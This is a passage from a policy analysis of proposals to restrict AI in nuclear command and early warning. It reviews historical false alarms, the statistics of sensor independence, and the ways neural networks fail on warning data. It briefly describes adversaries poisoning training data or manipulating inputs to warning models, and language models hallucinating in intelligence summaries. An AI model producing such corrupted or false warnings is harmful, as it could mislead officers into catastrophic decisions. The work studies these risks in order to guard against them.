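One defence of the rating is that officers and a second kind of sensor normally check an alert, so an error at this step does not by itself determine a decision. Another is that Saltini intends assessors to combine impact with the technical measures, so a very opaque model could get a high overall score even if its impact is moderate. The second defence fits her summary, which refers to "high-risk AI models", but not her recommendation, which selects areas of NC3 by integration risk alone.

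Other specialists disagree about how high the stakes are in early warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 workshop considered it low-stakes. But *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command*, a Federation memo by a policy fellow, groups it with decision support as an area of "significantly higher stakes". Saltini reports that Russian analysts see AI as especially valuable for processing radar data because they think a malfunction there would do comparatively little harm, though some worry about its effect in a crisis. All five nuclear-weapon states also regard AI as useful for early warning. A moratorium that left out early warning would therefore be easier to agree on, but it would not address the danger in Saltini's Taiwan scenario.

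The simplest fix is to split the category. Software that cleans up a signal or removes interference could keep its moderate rating, while software that classifies the signal as an attack or a false alarm would move up to "high". People would still argue about the boundary, because a filter that removes "interference" already treats part of the signal as not coming from a missile.

### Saltini's later work

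Saltini has since moved towards a different kind of rule. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, Saltini and Pan (2024) criticise rules that exclude "certain types of frontier AI systems", which is close to what she had proposed a year earlier. They object that such rules don't adapt as technology changes and don't guarantee to keep the chance of an accident below any particular level.

Saltini and Pan would rather limit the chance of an accidental launch and let each state decide how to stay below the limit. They model this approach on the regulation of civilian nuclear power. By 1986 the US regulator had set a goal that accidents at a reactor should cause a large release of radioactive material less than once in a million years of operation. For nuclear command, Saltini and Pan give the example of keeping the risk of an accidental launch below 1 in 10,000,000 a year.

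An analyst would estimate this risk with an event tree, which starts from a failure and assigns a probability to each safeguard failing in turn. Suppose a model reports a false attack once a year. Other systems fail to correct it one time in 1,000, operators then miss the error one time in 100, and leaders who receive the warning order a launch one time in 100. These figures are invented, but the calculation would look like this:

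1 × 1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000 per year

This one type of failure would reach the risk limit by itself, before the analyst added the other ways an accidental launch could begin. The result also depends heavily on how many of the model's errors operators catch. If they trusted the model so much that they missed half of its errors, the risk would rise to 1 in 200,000, fifty times the limit.

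Under this approach, a state could use a black-box model if its other safeguards were strong enough. Saltini and Pan see opacity as a reason to use probabilities, because engineers can't trace faults through such a model in the usual way. They admit that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may decide that even the lowest achievable risk is too high. This is a serious weakness, because the calculation depends most on estimates of how frightened people behave in a situation that has hardly ever occurred.

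Saltini (2025), in *Assessing the implications of integrating AI in nuclear decision-making systems*, does not repeat the call for a moratorium either. She asks the European Union to lead international talks and fund research on thresholds for high-risk uses. Her main principle is that an AI failure "should never result in catastrophic consequences". She writes that an opaque vision model in early warning would be very risky without verification and backup, but could be beneficial as a redundant addition if developers had largely dealt with hallucinations and cyberattack.

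She does not withdraw the 2023 proposal, and she still considers current deep-learning models unfit for high-stakes nuclear uses. But in 2023 she wanted every opaque model kept out until people could interpret it, however good the backup. By 2025 she was asking whether the rest of the system could compensate for the model's mistakes, a test that might let some opaque models in much sooner.

### Who else wants a ban?

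Several groups and experts want some kind of prohibition, but few of them propose a pause. International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War (IPPNW), which won the Nobel Peace Prize in 1985, wants the broadest ban. Its *Nuclear Weapons and AI* insists that none of the nine nuclear-armed states integrate AI into nuclear command and control, and the group has campaigned for a "permanent firewall" between the two. A permanent ban needs no exit condition, but it must define AI. If the term includes rule-based software, as it often does in this field, states would have to remove programs they have used for decades.

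*Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) proposes a binding ban on AI in "nuclear deployment pipelines", even under human oversight. It would also either ban AI advice on nuclear strategy or place tight technical limits on it. Its reasoning differs sharply from Saltini's. For military AI in general, the paper puts real-world performance ahead of interpretability, arguing that researchers have no good standard for measuring interpretability in complex models. If so, there is not yet a good way to decide when to end a moratorium that lasts until models are interpretable.

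The Future of Life Institute, a US group that campaigns on the dangers of AI, published *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (Chaudhry and Klein, 2023), which urges the United States to prohibit or very tightly constrain AI in the riskiest areas of military decision-making. Chaudhry and Klein also want people to understand the decision criteria of any system in NC3. This requirement is close to Saltini's interpretability condition but covers more systems, since it would also apply to a router.

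Kimball's proposals of July 2026 are narrower. He suggests that states should not use AI-assisted software to select targets for nuclear war plans, or to adjust targets once a nuclear conflict has begun. He would also keep algorithms that assist early warning physically disconnected from launch authority. A neural network could therefore help detect an attack, as long as it could not trigger a response. This would prevent an automatic launch, but not the accident in the Taiwan scenario, where a person trusts the machine's output and gives the order.

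Two days later, a meeting of Nobel laureates and other experts called for a treaty against "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command, according to Clarke's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (2026). In the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026), Nikita Gryazin says he thinks a treaty deserves serious consideration but will take time. As minimum conditions for human control in the meantime, he says leaders must know when AI has produced an assessment, be able to challenge its assumptions and stated confidence, and have the authority and time to disregard it.

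### Experts who prefer human control or testing

Other specialists would restrict what AI may do without human involvement, but not which models may be used. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University made such proposals before a planned US-Chinese summit in September 2026. According to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*, Jiang wants red lines that bar AI from independently deciding to use nuclear weapons or autonomously attacking nuclear command systems. Sisson wants only humans to be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's NC3. Scharre and Depp also treat agreement on human control as a valuable first step.

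These rules are politically easier than a ban on a type of model, but their wording is no clearer. SIPRI finds that states have no shared definition of "human control" or "human in the loop", and that this holds back common standards. Jiang wants a shared definition so that the two governments can't use the same words for different amounts of machine autonomy.

Others prefer assessment to prohibition. The Federation of American Scientists lists options that include clear limits on AI in launch-related functions, a special testing regime and a preference for low-risk uses such as maintenance. Shanahan writes that the goal "is not to halt AI adoption", but accepts that careful evaluation might show that some uses need to be banned outright. Rautenbach's *Machine Learning and Nuclear Command* (2022), which predates Saltini's proposal, lists keeping AI out altogether under "unsatisfactory solutions".

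Of these authors, only Saltini proposed a halt that would end when the technology improved, and her later work takes a different approach. Keeping AI out of the launch decision itself has much wider support. The arguments for a moratorium don't depend on how many experts support it, but its supporters can't claim a consensus.

### A clearer definition, and some hard cases

The most useful parts of these proposals can be combined. The commentary names a recognisable technology, neural networks. The November report limits the halt to certain functions, though early warning has to be among them. A workable text might read:

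> Nuclear-armed states will not deploy any neural network, including foundation models, that helps judge whether a nuclear attack is under way or about to begin, proposes nuclear responses or targets, or authorises a launch. A state may exempt a particular model once the model has passed agreed robustness tests and qualified people can trace the reasons for its outputs well enough to check them.

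The exit condition applies to one model at a time, so a small classifier that researchers fully understood could meet it before any language model did. It also replaces "entirely interpretable" with the practical aim that people can check a model's reasons, though someone would still have to write tests for that.

This wording would fairly clearly allow existing rule-based warning software, as well as neural networks for maintenance, training and routing messages. A routing network might fail to deliver a launch order, but the moratorium is mainly meant to prevent mistaken launches, and states already have strong reasons to ensure their orders arrive. Laboratories could keep testing models on recorded data, since no model could qualify for an exemption without such tests. The US halt to nuclear test explosions in 1992 similarly allowed computer simulation. Rule-based software written by a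 language model would also be allowed, provided that engineers could read the finished program.

The filter for false tracks would fall under the ban if it used a neural network, because removing a track is part of judging whether there is an attack. A state could still use a simpler filter with readable steps, but that filter might leave more false tracks on the screen. If it did, the moratorium would make the warning system less accurate but easier to check.

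The Pentagon's planned engine for combining data on space and missile threats is a harder case. The wording would let officers use it for missile defence, but would apply as soon as they used the same display to judge whether a nuclear attack had begun, even if the software had not changed. A definition based on use at least addresses what the Federation of American Scientists calls "function creep", the gradual spread of a tool into more sensitive work. But officers in a crisis will look at whatever screen is in front of them, so the rule might require keeping the engine out of the warning centre.

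Intelligence work is harder still, because a language model's summary can influence an attack assessment from outside NC3, as in the earlier example. If "helps to judge" includes every such influence, the moratorium would extend to much of a country's intelligence service, which no government is likely to accept. If the phrase includes only models whose outputs go directly to the people assessing an attack, the moratorium would not cover the summary. The narrower reading is more realistic, and Gryazin's condition that leaders know when AI has produced an assessment would partly address the influences it leaves out.

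The most difficult case is a neural network that runs beside the existing warning system as an extra check. It only flags to officers that a signal looks like sunlight, and can't raise or cancel an alarm. The draft would ban this model because it helps officers judge whether there is an attack, whereas Saltini's 2025 brief might permit it, since the older system would keep working if the model failed. Exempting such checks would preserve one of the main possible benefits of AI, fewer false alarms. The exemption would be safe only if officers still weighed the original data themselves after seeing the model's output.

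## What do past false alarms show about the reliability a warning system needs?

In 1979 and 1980, computers at the US warning headquarters reported Soviet attacks that were not happening. Officers recognised the errors within minutes, mainly because the satellites and radars showed no missiles. Cross-checking helped less in the Soviet Union in 1983, where an officer had to decide before radar could check the warning, and in Russia in 1995, where the radar had detected a real rocket. The four cases suggest that a warning system can tolerate imperfect parts as long as they do not fail together.

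### November 1979: test data on a live display

On 9 November 1979 a simulated Soviet attack appeared on NORAD's live warning display. Defense Secretary Harold Brown explained the error to President Carter in a memo attached to Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979). The display showed more than 200 incoming submarine-launched missiles, but the radars that should have seen them were working normally and had detected nothing, and satellites had detected no launches. Officers at command centres in Nebraska and the Pentagon, which received some sensor data directly, noticed the contradiction within sixty seconds.

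Brown wrote that officers judged the warning false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts NORAD's assessment at eight minutes. During the alert, ten fighters took off, and so did the president's airborne command post, without the president on board.

The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) attributes the false alarm to attack-simulation software that NORAD was using to test its computers, whose output somehow crossed into the live display. It calls the popular story that someone loaded a training tape by mistake a distortion. After a four-month investigation, NORAD's commander reported that his staff could not reproduce the exact failure and that human error, computer error or both might have caused it (Hartinger, 1980).

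Brown had already told Carter that new rules for connecting the test computer "eliminated" the possibility of a repeat. But in March 1980 test data was mistaken for real data on two consecutive days, according to the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980). On the first day, a radar's computer treated a simulated target as real. On the second, an operator in Australia set a switch incorrectly. Officers caught both errors quickly, partly because they knew tests were under way. NORAD later moved its testing to a separate facility, which cost $16 million according to *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) by Congress's auditors, the GAO.

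### June 1980: a faulty chip

NORAD constantly sent messages to the other command posts to check that the lines worked. The messages had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in place of the number of missiles. In 1980, a 46-cent chip in a communications device began randomly replacing some of the zeros with 2s. Hart and Goldwater (1980) investigated the resulting false alerts for the Senate in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*.

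At about 2.25 a.m. on 3 June, two submarine-launched missiles appeared on the display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled US bombers and land-based missiles. Eighteen seconds later the display showed many more. Within about two minutes SAC had ordered its bomber crews to board and start their engines. SAC's screen then cleared, and later showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for the first twelve minutes, then showed 200 missiles. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980) explains that NORAD's screen received its data by another route and never showed the false attack.

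Hart and Goldwater found that three clues had exposed the error. No sensor had detected a missile, the numbers did not follow any sequence a real attack would produce, and the command posts were seeing different numbers. In *False Missile Alerts*, Brown (1980) told Carter that the right people had recognised the error within two to three minutes.

Yet SAC's alert lasted 33 minutes, longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia. Podvig (2023), in *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms*, reconstructs the delay from declassified records. NORAD reported "all clear" at 2.28 and judged the data false at 2.40. Nine minutes later, the Pentagon's duty officer raised the alert to a threat assessment conference, which brings in senior commanders, and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. Hart and Goldwater describe this conference as a way to end the incident and make sure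 everyone knew there was no threat. Podvig finds that explanation "way too generous" and thinks the officers kept following their checklists partly because no checklist had an option for a display they did not trust.

On 6 June NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to reproduce the fault, and the false missiles appeared again. Engineers had added software to prevent this, but it failed. SAC's crews started their engines again, and SAC took 17 minutes to end its alert.

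Podvig concludes that having a human in the loop guarantees little. He also doubts that the technology matters as much as the design of the command network and the assumptions behind it. The repairs were ordinary engineering, which partly supports his view. NORAD changed the format of the test message, added a check that outgoing messages matched the incoming data, and installed a screen showing what it was sending to others. But to make these changes, engineers had to know what each stage of the system was supposed to do. Podvig writes that if the false picture had come from an AI model, a call to NORAD might not have settled the matter, because NORAD might not have known how the model produced it.

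However, not every failure could be fully explained, even when the software was readable. According to the National Security Archive, Brown later told Carter that NORAD could not make the suspected chip fail again in tests. A moratorium that required every error to be fully explained would hold neural networks to a standard that older equipment has not always met.

### 1983 and 1995: alarms that a second sensor could not quickly settle

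Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of the warning bunker south of Moscow when, shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported missile launches from the United States. The United States was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) describes a period of high political tension. The satellites had probably mistaken sunlight reflected from high cloud for rocket plumes.

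The system reported five missiles, and Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. By his own later account, he decided within about five minutes that the alarm was false. He also distrusted the satellites, whose software he knew well because he spent most of his working time adjusting it. Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018) adds that the system had entered service the year before the alarm, although it was not fully ready. Ground radar, which would have detected real missiles some minutes later, showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm*.

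Petrov was right, but his main argument would have failed if the same fault had shown 500 missiles. It is unclear how close the error came to causing a war. Petrov could only report to his superiors, and Soviet forces were organised mainly to survive an attack and retaliate afterwards, not to fire on warning.

On 25 January 1995 a Russian radar detected a research rocket launched from Norway. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the message never reached the radar crews, according to the Nuclear Museum. On radar the rocket resembled a US Trident missile fired from a submarine (Wright, 2015, *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*). A duty general sent the alert to the highest levels, and President Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase was activated, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Strategic Command and Control*.

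The rocket's path revealed the mistake. In an account collected by Russia Matters, an officer at the radar station told the newspaper Izvestia that the rocket was heading towards Spitsbergen, an Arctic island. The Federation of American Scientists writes that the confusion lasted "a few minutes". No better figure is available because, as PONARS Eurasia's *Reducing the Risk of Accidental Launch* points out, Russia has never officially disclosed the details. The Russian military insisted that its system had worked because it stopped the alarm in time. *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) uses the episode as the starting point for a timeline of an accidental nuclear war.

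A second type of sensor would not have exposed this error, because an infrared satellite with a view of the launch would have detected a real rocket plume and seemed to confirm the alarm. The radar crews needed Norway's message or a few more minutes of tracking to recognize the error.

### How often US officers had to evaluate a warning

Hart and Goldwater published counts of US warning conferences held over eighteen months. The first level, a missile display conference, is a call among duty officers at the command posts.

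| Period | Routine display conferences | Display conferences on possible threats to North America | Threat assessment conferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 1,544 | 78 | 2 |
| January–June 1980 | 2,159 | 69 | 2 |

Duty officers held about seven display conferences a day. The routine ones followed when sensors detected a heat source or other physical event, or when someone repositioned a sensor. Officers never convened a missile attack conference, the highest level, which would have included the president.

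Besides the computer errors of November 1979 and June 1980, two other events led to threat assessment conferences. In October 1979 a radar in Oregon mistook a falling rocket body for a submarine-launched missile. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) recounts that William Odom, a White House military aide, took the call at four in the morning and wondered how to spend "the remaining four or five minutes". In March 1980 the Soviet Union fired four missiles in a training exercise, and the possible impact area of one included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). Unlike in the computer errors, when the sensors had detected nothing, in these two cases they had detected real objects that the computers or officers had to identify.

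The counts leave out computer faults that never led to a conference. NORAD kept no record of these before June 1980, and its spokesmen could only estimate that they happened two or three times a year. Other gaps come from secrecy. On 28 May 1980 the faulty chip put 2,020 missiles on SAC's screen for six seconds, but the public did not learn of this until 2012. The government did not release another Department of Defense memo from that June, *False Missile Alerts* (1980), until January 2025, and even then it withheld the passage on what commands should do when a warning appeared.

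Experts also disagree about how dangerous the known cases were. Hart and Goldwater wrote that the United States was in no way close to nuclear war in June 1980. GAO told Congress in 1985 that US forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The political scientist Scott Sagan has argued that the same errors might have ended worse during a crisis or a Soviet missile test.

The record of past false alarms is too small to settle how reliable a warning system needs to be. Even if the four main cases were a fair sample, four good outcomes out of four would be statistically compatible with a failure rate of about 50 per cent. They are not a fair sample, because governments chose what to release and a false alarm that had started a nuclear war might have left nobody to study it.

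### The arithmetic of a rare attack

A calculation can show what a warning system needs even though history cannot supply the true rates. All the figures here are illustrative. Suppose that one warning event in a million is a real attack. A sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks and raises a false alarm on one harmless event in 10,000. Among 100 million events, there would be 100 attacks:

| What raises the alarm | Alarms from real attacks | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is real |
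|---|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 99 | 10,000 | About 1% |
| Two independent sensors | 98 | 1 | About 99% |
| Two sensors, where the second repeats 10% of the first's false alarms | 98 | 1,000 | About 9% |

Harmless events are so much more common than attacks that even a tiny error rate produces about a hundred false alarms for every real one. The first result seems wrong to many people because the sensor is 99 per cent accurate at spotting attacks.

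The other two rows follow from a simple rule for updating odds:

odds after an alarm = odds before × (chance of an alarm if there is an attack ÷ chance of an alarm if there is not)

For one sensor, the fraction in brackets is 0.99 ÷ 0.0001, or 9,900, so the first alarm moves the odds of an attack from one in a million to about 1 to 100. If the second sensor is independent, its alarm multiplies the odds by 9,900 again, to about 98 to 1. If it repeats a tenth of the first sensor's false alarms, the fraction is a thousand times smaller, 0.99 ÷ 0.1 or 9.9, and the odds rise only to about 1 to 10. The second sensor's accuracy when tested alone is the same in both cases.

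If the second sensor repeated even 1 per cent of the first one's false alarms, the chance that a double alarm was real would fall to about 50 per cent.

Officers' judgement of an alarm also depends on how likely they thought an attack was beforehand. If officers in a crisis believed that one event in 10,000 was an attack, they would judge the double alarm in the last row about 91 per cent likely to be real, not 9 per cent. An AI summary that wrongly reported an adversary dispersing its missiles could raise their starting estimate in this way without affecting any sensor.

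### Could anyone test a system to this standard?

To match the two independent sensors, a single system would have to cut its false alarms to about one in 100 million events. Nobody could demonstrate that from operational experience. As a rule of thumb, showing that a system raises a false alarm on at most one in N events takes about 3N events without a false alarm, which here means 300 million. At the pace of early 1980, about 4,500 conferences a year, this would take some 67,000 years. Showing that one sensor raises a false alarm on at most one event in 10,000 would take about seven years. Engineers can run simulated events much faster, but then the result depends on how closely the simulation resembles reality.

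Splitting the job between two sensors makes each one testable, but it is still hard to prove that their errors are independent. Testers would need about 300 false alarms from the first sensor to show that the second repeats no more than 1 per cent of them. The first sensor in this example produces roughly one false alarm every two years, so collecting 300 would take more than 600 years.

Engineers therefore rely on physics as well as testing, since sunlight that causes a false alarm from a satellite doesn't affect radar. They can make a similar argument for independence about rule-based software, but not easily about a neural network. Two separate networks might make the same mistake if developers trained them on the same simulated attacks. This seems a better technical reason to restrict black-box models than the fact that they make errors, since every sensor does.

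### One model for both data streams

Dual phenomenology relies on officers comparing satellite and radar results processed by separate equipment. A fused model would combine both streams into a single assessment, such as "attack, 97 per cent". The Defense Innovation Unit's planned engine would combine satellite and radar data in a broadly similar way, though Agahi expects such tools to help officers verify warnings.

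The physical sensors would remain independent, but the assessment could lose that independence in at least two ways. The model might rely almost entirely on satellite data, because they arrive first, while officers assumed that its output reflected both sensors. Or the satellite's alarm might lead the model to classify a faint, ambiguous radar return as a missile. Either way, officers would count one mistake as two pieces of evidence. They might believe they were in the second row of the example's table when they were in the first or third.

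A well-calibrated model that fuses data from two sensors could in principle be more accurate than two separate yes-or-no alarms, because it could use signals too weak to trigger either alarm. Its developers would have to show that warnings it gave with 97 per cent confidence were right about 97 per cent of the time, even though the events it warns of almost never happen. If they could not, officers would need to see the separate sensor results to judge the model's answer.

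None of the four historical cases involved a learned model, so they cannot show how often such a model would fail or how obvious its failures would be. But all three clues from June 1980 could disappear if a model that fused the sensor data replaced the older displays. Officers would have no separate sensor readings to compare with its output. The model might produce a plausible sequence of missiles instead of a random string of 2s, because it would have learned from examples what attacks look like. Every command post would also receive the same false information.

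The US military adopted a partial remedy in 1980. SAC's duty officer had been under orders to alert the bomber force at any indication of an attack. After the June incidents, SAC required the officer, under most conditions, to compare NORAD's warning with data sent directly from the sensors before alerting the bombers. That month the Joint Chiefs also told commands not to move forces on a computer-generated warning unless direct sensor data confirmed it. The same rule could apply to a fused model, as long as the satellite and radar data still reached officers by routes that bypassed the model.

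## How could a machine-learning model fail on missile-warning data?

Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack, so developers have to train a neural network to recognise one using other data, such as simulations and recordings of test flights, space launches and regional wars. The model may work very well on data like its training examples and badly on anything else, with no sign of the difference. Most public measurements of this problem come from related tasks, such as sorting aerial photographs or finding drones in thermal images. They show how such models fail, but they don't establish how often a real warning system would fail.

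### Learning to recognise an attack without any attacks

By July 2025, the US Space Force's missile-warning unit had tracked thousands of missile launches and tens of thousands of infrared events in two years, according to Buckley Space Force Base. *First Warning*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, recounts that Iran launched some 300 ballistic missiles, cruise missiles and attack drones at Israel on 13 April 2024 alone. But Iran's weapons were regional and flew about a thousand miles. A nuclear attack on North America would come from silos and submarines that have never fired in war, perhaps alongside decoys and attempts to blind the satellites.

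Public researchers have far less data. *Deep learning based infrared small object segmentation* (2025), a review of methods for finding faint, distant objects, describes one collection with only 500 real images and a later one with 1,000. A collection of ships seen from space has 48 images. Armed forces hold much more, but the Air Force Institute of Technology's *AFIT Sensor and Scene Emulation Tool* explains that real sensors cannot practically supply large amounts of data whose true content is known. The institute therefore built a simulator, ASSET, which calculates what an infrared sensor would record, including the sensor's noise and flaws.

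Simulated images can be a poor substitute for real ones. Liiv, Soodla and colleagues (2026), in *Training with synthetic data for drone detection in thermal imagery*, trained three families of detector to find drones in thermal images. In two families, 20,000 synthetic images gave no better results than 100 real ones. The synthetic images did better in the third, which learned almost nothing from the 100 real ones. One reason the synthetic images fell short was that the simulated drones were too uniform, while real drones heat unevenly. In all three families, training on synthetic images first and real ones afterwards worked better than training on real ones alone.

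Those images only imitated the look of infrared. ASSET, which simulates data from the physics of the sensor and the scene, seems to do much better. Space Systems Command's *ASSET Powers the Future of Physics-Based Data Simulation* describes a wide-view infrared sensor that the United States launched in 2022. Developers built its data-processing software on ASSET's output before launch. When real data arrived, the software needed "only minimal adjustments", which saved more than six months. This is the best public evidence that simulation can prepare warning software for a real sensor, but it comes from an award announcement that gives no error rates and no indication of whether the software used a neural network. The real data could also confirm only the parts of the simulation that occur in peacetime, such as clouds and sensor noise, and not the simulated attacks.

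Mixing real and simulated training data can also cause failures. Suppose developers train a classifier on real recordings of harmless events and simulated recordings of attacks. Any flaw found only in the simulated images, such as slightly smooth noise, will then distinguish attacks from harmless events, and training will reward the network for using it. The classifier would score very well in tests on similar data but might classify a real attack as harmless because the recording lacked the flaw. Developers can reduce this risk by simulating harmless events too, provided they realise the flaw might exist.

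Networks trained on the same simulated attacks may also share their mistakes. ASSET is already widely used, and Space Systems Command lists several missile-warning programmes that ASSET supports, including the next generation of infrared satellites, a separate group of medium-orbit satellites and a new ground system. ASSET simulates only optical and infrared sensors, so radar would still offer an independent check.

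### Unfamiliar launches and skies

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. A network will still produce scores for inputs unlike its training examples, but training does not determine what those scores will be. A missile whose engine burns for half the usual time could cause such a shift, as could ice cloud lit from an angle absent from the training images. Distribution shift also affects radar. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of software that identifies objects in radar images, notes that the statistics of such images are highly sensitive to the sensor and the viewing angle.

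In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues measured how much this can matter. Working mostly at US Navy and Air Force laboratories, they trained 50 copies of a small network to recognise ten types of target in simulated radar images. The copies differed only in their random starting weights and other chance details of training.

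| Test images | Worst copy | Average | Best copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, held back from training | 88% | 94% | 97% |
| Real, similar viewing angle | 70% | 79% | 87% |
| Real, much steeper viewing angle | 11% | 54% | 96% |

The last row is based on only 114 images of two types of target, so its exact figures are unreliable. Even so, copies that performed almost equally well on simulated images performed very differently when the viewing angle changed, so an engineer who tested only on simulated images could not have known which copy to choose.

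The same experiment offers some encouragement, because a crude fix greatly improved the results. Before the researchers added heavy artificial noise to the training images, the copies scored between 11 and 26 per cent on a set of real images, not much better than guessing among ten types. With the noise, they scored between 73 and 92 per cent. But the researchers chose the amount of noise by checking results on real images, which nobody could do for a nuclear attack.

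Losses on optical images are often smaller. Almansour and Tonguz (2026), in *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models*, trained three networks on one collection of aerial photographs and tested them on two others. Accuracy fell from 97–99 per cent to 84–93 per cent, even though the scene types were the same. *REOBench* (2025) tested large models for satellite imagery on twelve kinds of image disturbance and found noticeable losses.

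Such losses would be easier to tolerate if software could reliably recognise an unfamiliar input and pass it to a person. Almansour and Tonguz tried six methods that examine one image at a time. When set to catch 95 per cent of unfamiliar images, the methods also flagged 83 to 88 per cent of familiar ones. An alert that fired on more than four in five ordinary events would soon be useless in a warning centre.

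Methods that compare a whole batch of images with the training data generally worked better, and one did well with batches of just 16. They could help reveal gradual changes, such as an ageing sensor. They are much less suited to a first missile launch, because officers cannot wait for 15 more before deciding whether it is unusual. Using 16 frames of the same launch would not solve this, because a batch of nearly identical images will look odd beside a varied reference set even if the launch is ordinary.

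A model may classify an unfamiliar input correctly and a familiar one incorrectly. One of the networks that Rainey and colleagues studied in detail correctly classified 91 per cent of a set of simulated images, although the detector had flagged 92 per cent of the set as unfamiliar. Another misclassified about a quarter of the real images that the detector had passed as familiar. An operator who relied on the detector would have discarded many correct answers from the first network and accepted many wrong ones from the second.

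Researchers are making progress on this problem. *Rethinking Representations for Cross-Domain Infrared Small Target Detection* (2026) presents a training method that prevented more than half of the false alarms when detectors processed infrared images from unfamiliar sources. A similar improvement would help nuclear warning only modestly, because attacks are so rare that even with half as many false alarms, nearly every alarm from a single sensor would still be false.

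### Confidence that does not fall when accuracy does

A model that made more mistakes in bad conditions would be less dangerous if its stated confidence fell at the same time. Calibration is the agreement between the two. Researchers often measure it by sorting a model's answers into bands according to confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each band:

expected calibration error = sum over bands of (share of answers in band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

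Suppose 60 of a model's 100 answers have an average confidence of 95 per cent, and 57 of them are right. Their accuracy is also 95 per cent, so there is no gap. The other 40 have an average confidence of 70 per cent, but only 20 are right, a gap of 20 points. The calibration error weights each gap by its group's share of the answers, so it is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 20, or 8 points.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) ran one of the broadest recent tests on overhead images. They tested 16 image models, some of them foundation models for satellite imagery, on images degraded with simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur at five levels of severity. The models averaged 84 per cent accuracy on clean images.

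| Disturbance | Accuracy at the middle level | Accuracy at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 34% | 15% |
| Sensor noise | 15% | 8% |
| Motion blur | 66% | 47% |

The heaviest cloud covers the whole image, so nobody should expect good answers there, but it is worrying that the models' confidence stayed high. Calibration error rose from about 4 points on clean images to between 32 and 82 points under the heaviest cloud, depending on the model, and almost every model was overconfident.

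A typical classifier can be highly confident about a meaningless image because it has no "none of these" option. Its last step turns raw scores into shares that add up to 100 per cent, so one label can still get a large share. Lehmann and colleagues found that in the models trained on satellite imagery, the internal numbers changed relatively little when the image deteriorated, and they suggest this is another reason confidence stayed high. They present this as a hypothesis because their evidence is a correlation across models.

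The usual fixes did not solve the problem. Rescaling all of a model's confidence scores using clean images, a common method, left the satellite-trained models with the same 40-point calibration error as before under medium cloud. Averaging five separately trained final layers helped somewhat, but made one model worse under the heaviest cloud. A more elaborate final layer roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images. The researchers also let the models abstain on the 10 per cent of images where they were least confident. As the disturbance grew, this stopped improving accuracy on the remaining images because the models were often confident when wrong.

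These tests applied artificial disturbances to ordinary satellite and aerial images, and the researchers trained only the last part of each model. A warning model trained in full on infrared data might be better calibrated. But a developer would have to show this under degraded conditions, because good calibration on clean images barely predicted which models stayed well calibrated under cloud.

### Corrupted training data and manipulated inputs

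The failures described so far can happen without an adversary, but an adversary could also cause failures by corrupting a model's training data or manipulating the inputs to a trained model. Corrupted training data can teach a network a false association that ordinary tests never trigger. Manipulated inputs exploit the way a network adds up many small contributions, so changes too slight for a person to notice may together alter the result.

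Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues (2023), in *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context*, considered both dangers in a project for the US State Department. They warn that corrupted data could cause unintended escalation or leave leaders unable to decide. Officers who suspected tampering might also stop believing correct warnings, so an attacker might not need to fool the model. Isolating the computers from the internet would help but not be enough. Wehsener and colleagues point to Stuxnet, malware that reached an isolated Iranian nuclear site, and to the weak security of many defence contractors.

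Each data source a model uses is another one to protect. Mishra and Reiner describe Pathfinder, a NORAD tool that combines data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. Such a tool can reveal threats that separate systems missed, but its operators must trust the data from all those sensors.

Physics limits what an attacker can do. A large rocket engine gives off so much heat that hiding it from a satellite is much harder than altering a photograph. A state planning a first strike would want the model to miss the launch. Few governments would gain from making a rival believe that it was under nuclear attack, though a third party might. Wehsener and colleagues give no measurements of how easily any of this could be done, and armed forces are unlikely to publish their own. The danger is plausible, but its size is much less certain than that of distribution shift.

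### False statements in intelligence summaries

Language models, unlike launch classifiers, can fail by writing a false sentence. A language model builds text by repeatedly choosing a likely next word, and a likely sentence may be untrue. For example, a model might receive a satellite alert and a folder of reports, none of which mentions a planned test. Because many past accounts of single launches do mention one, the model might write that the launch is "consistent with an announced test" even though no test was announced.

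Saltini warns that hallucination could make a model analyzing sensor data miss a real threat as well as report a false one. When a model summarizes reports, the closest equivalent is a statement that the reports do not support. Developers can require the model to cite a report for every claim, and an analyst could then catch an unsupported one by opening the citation.

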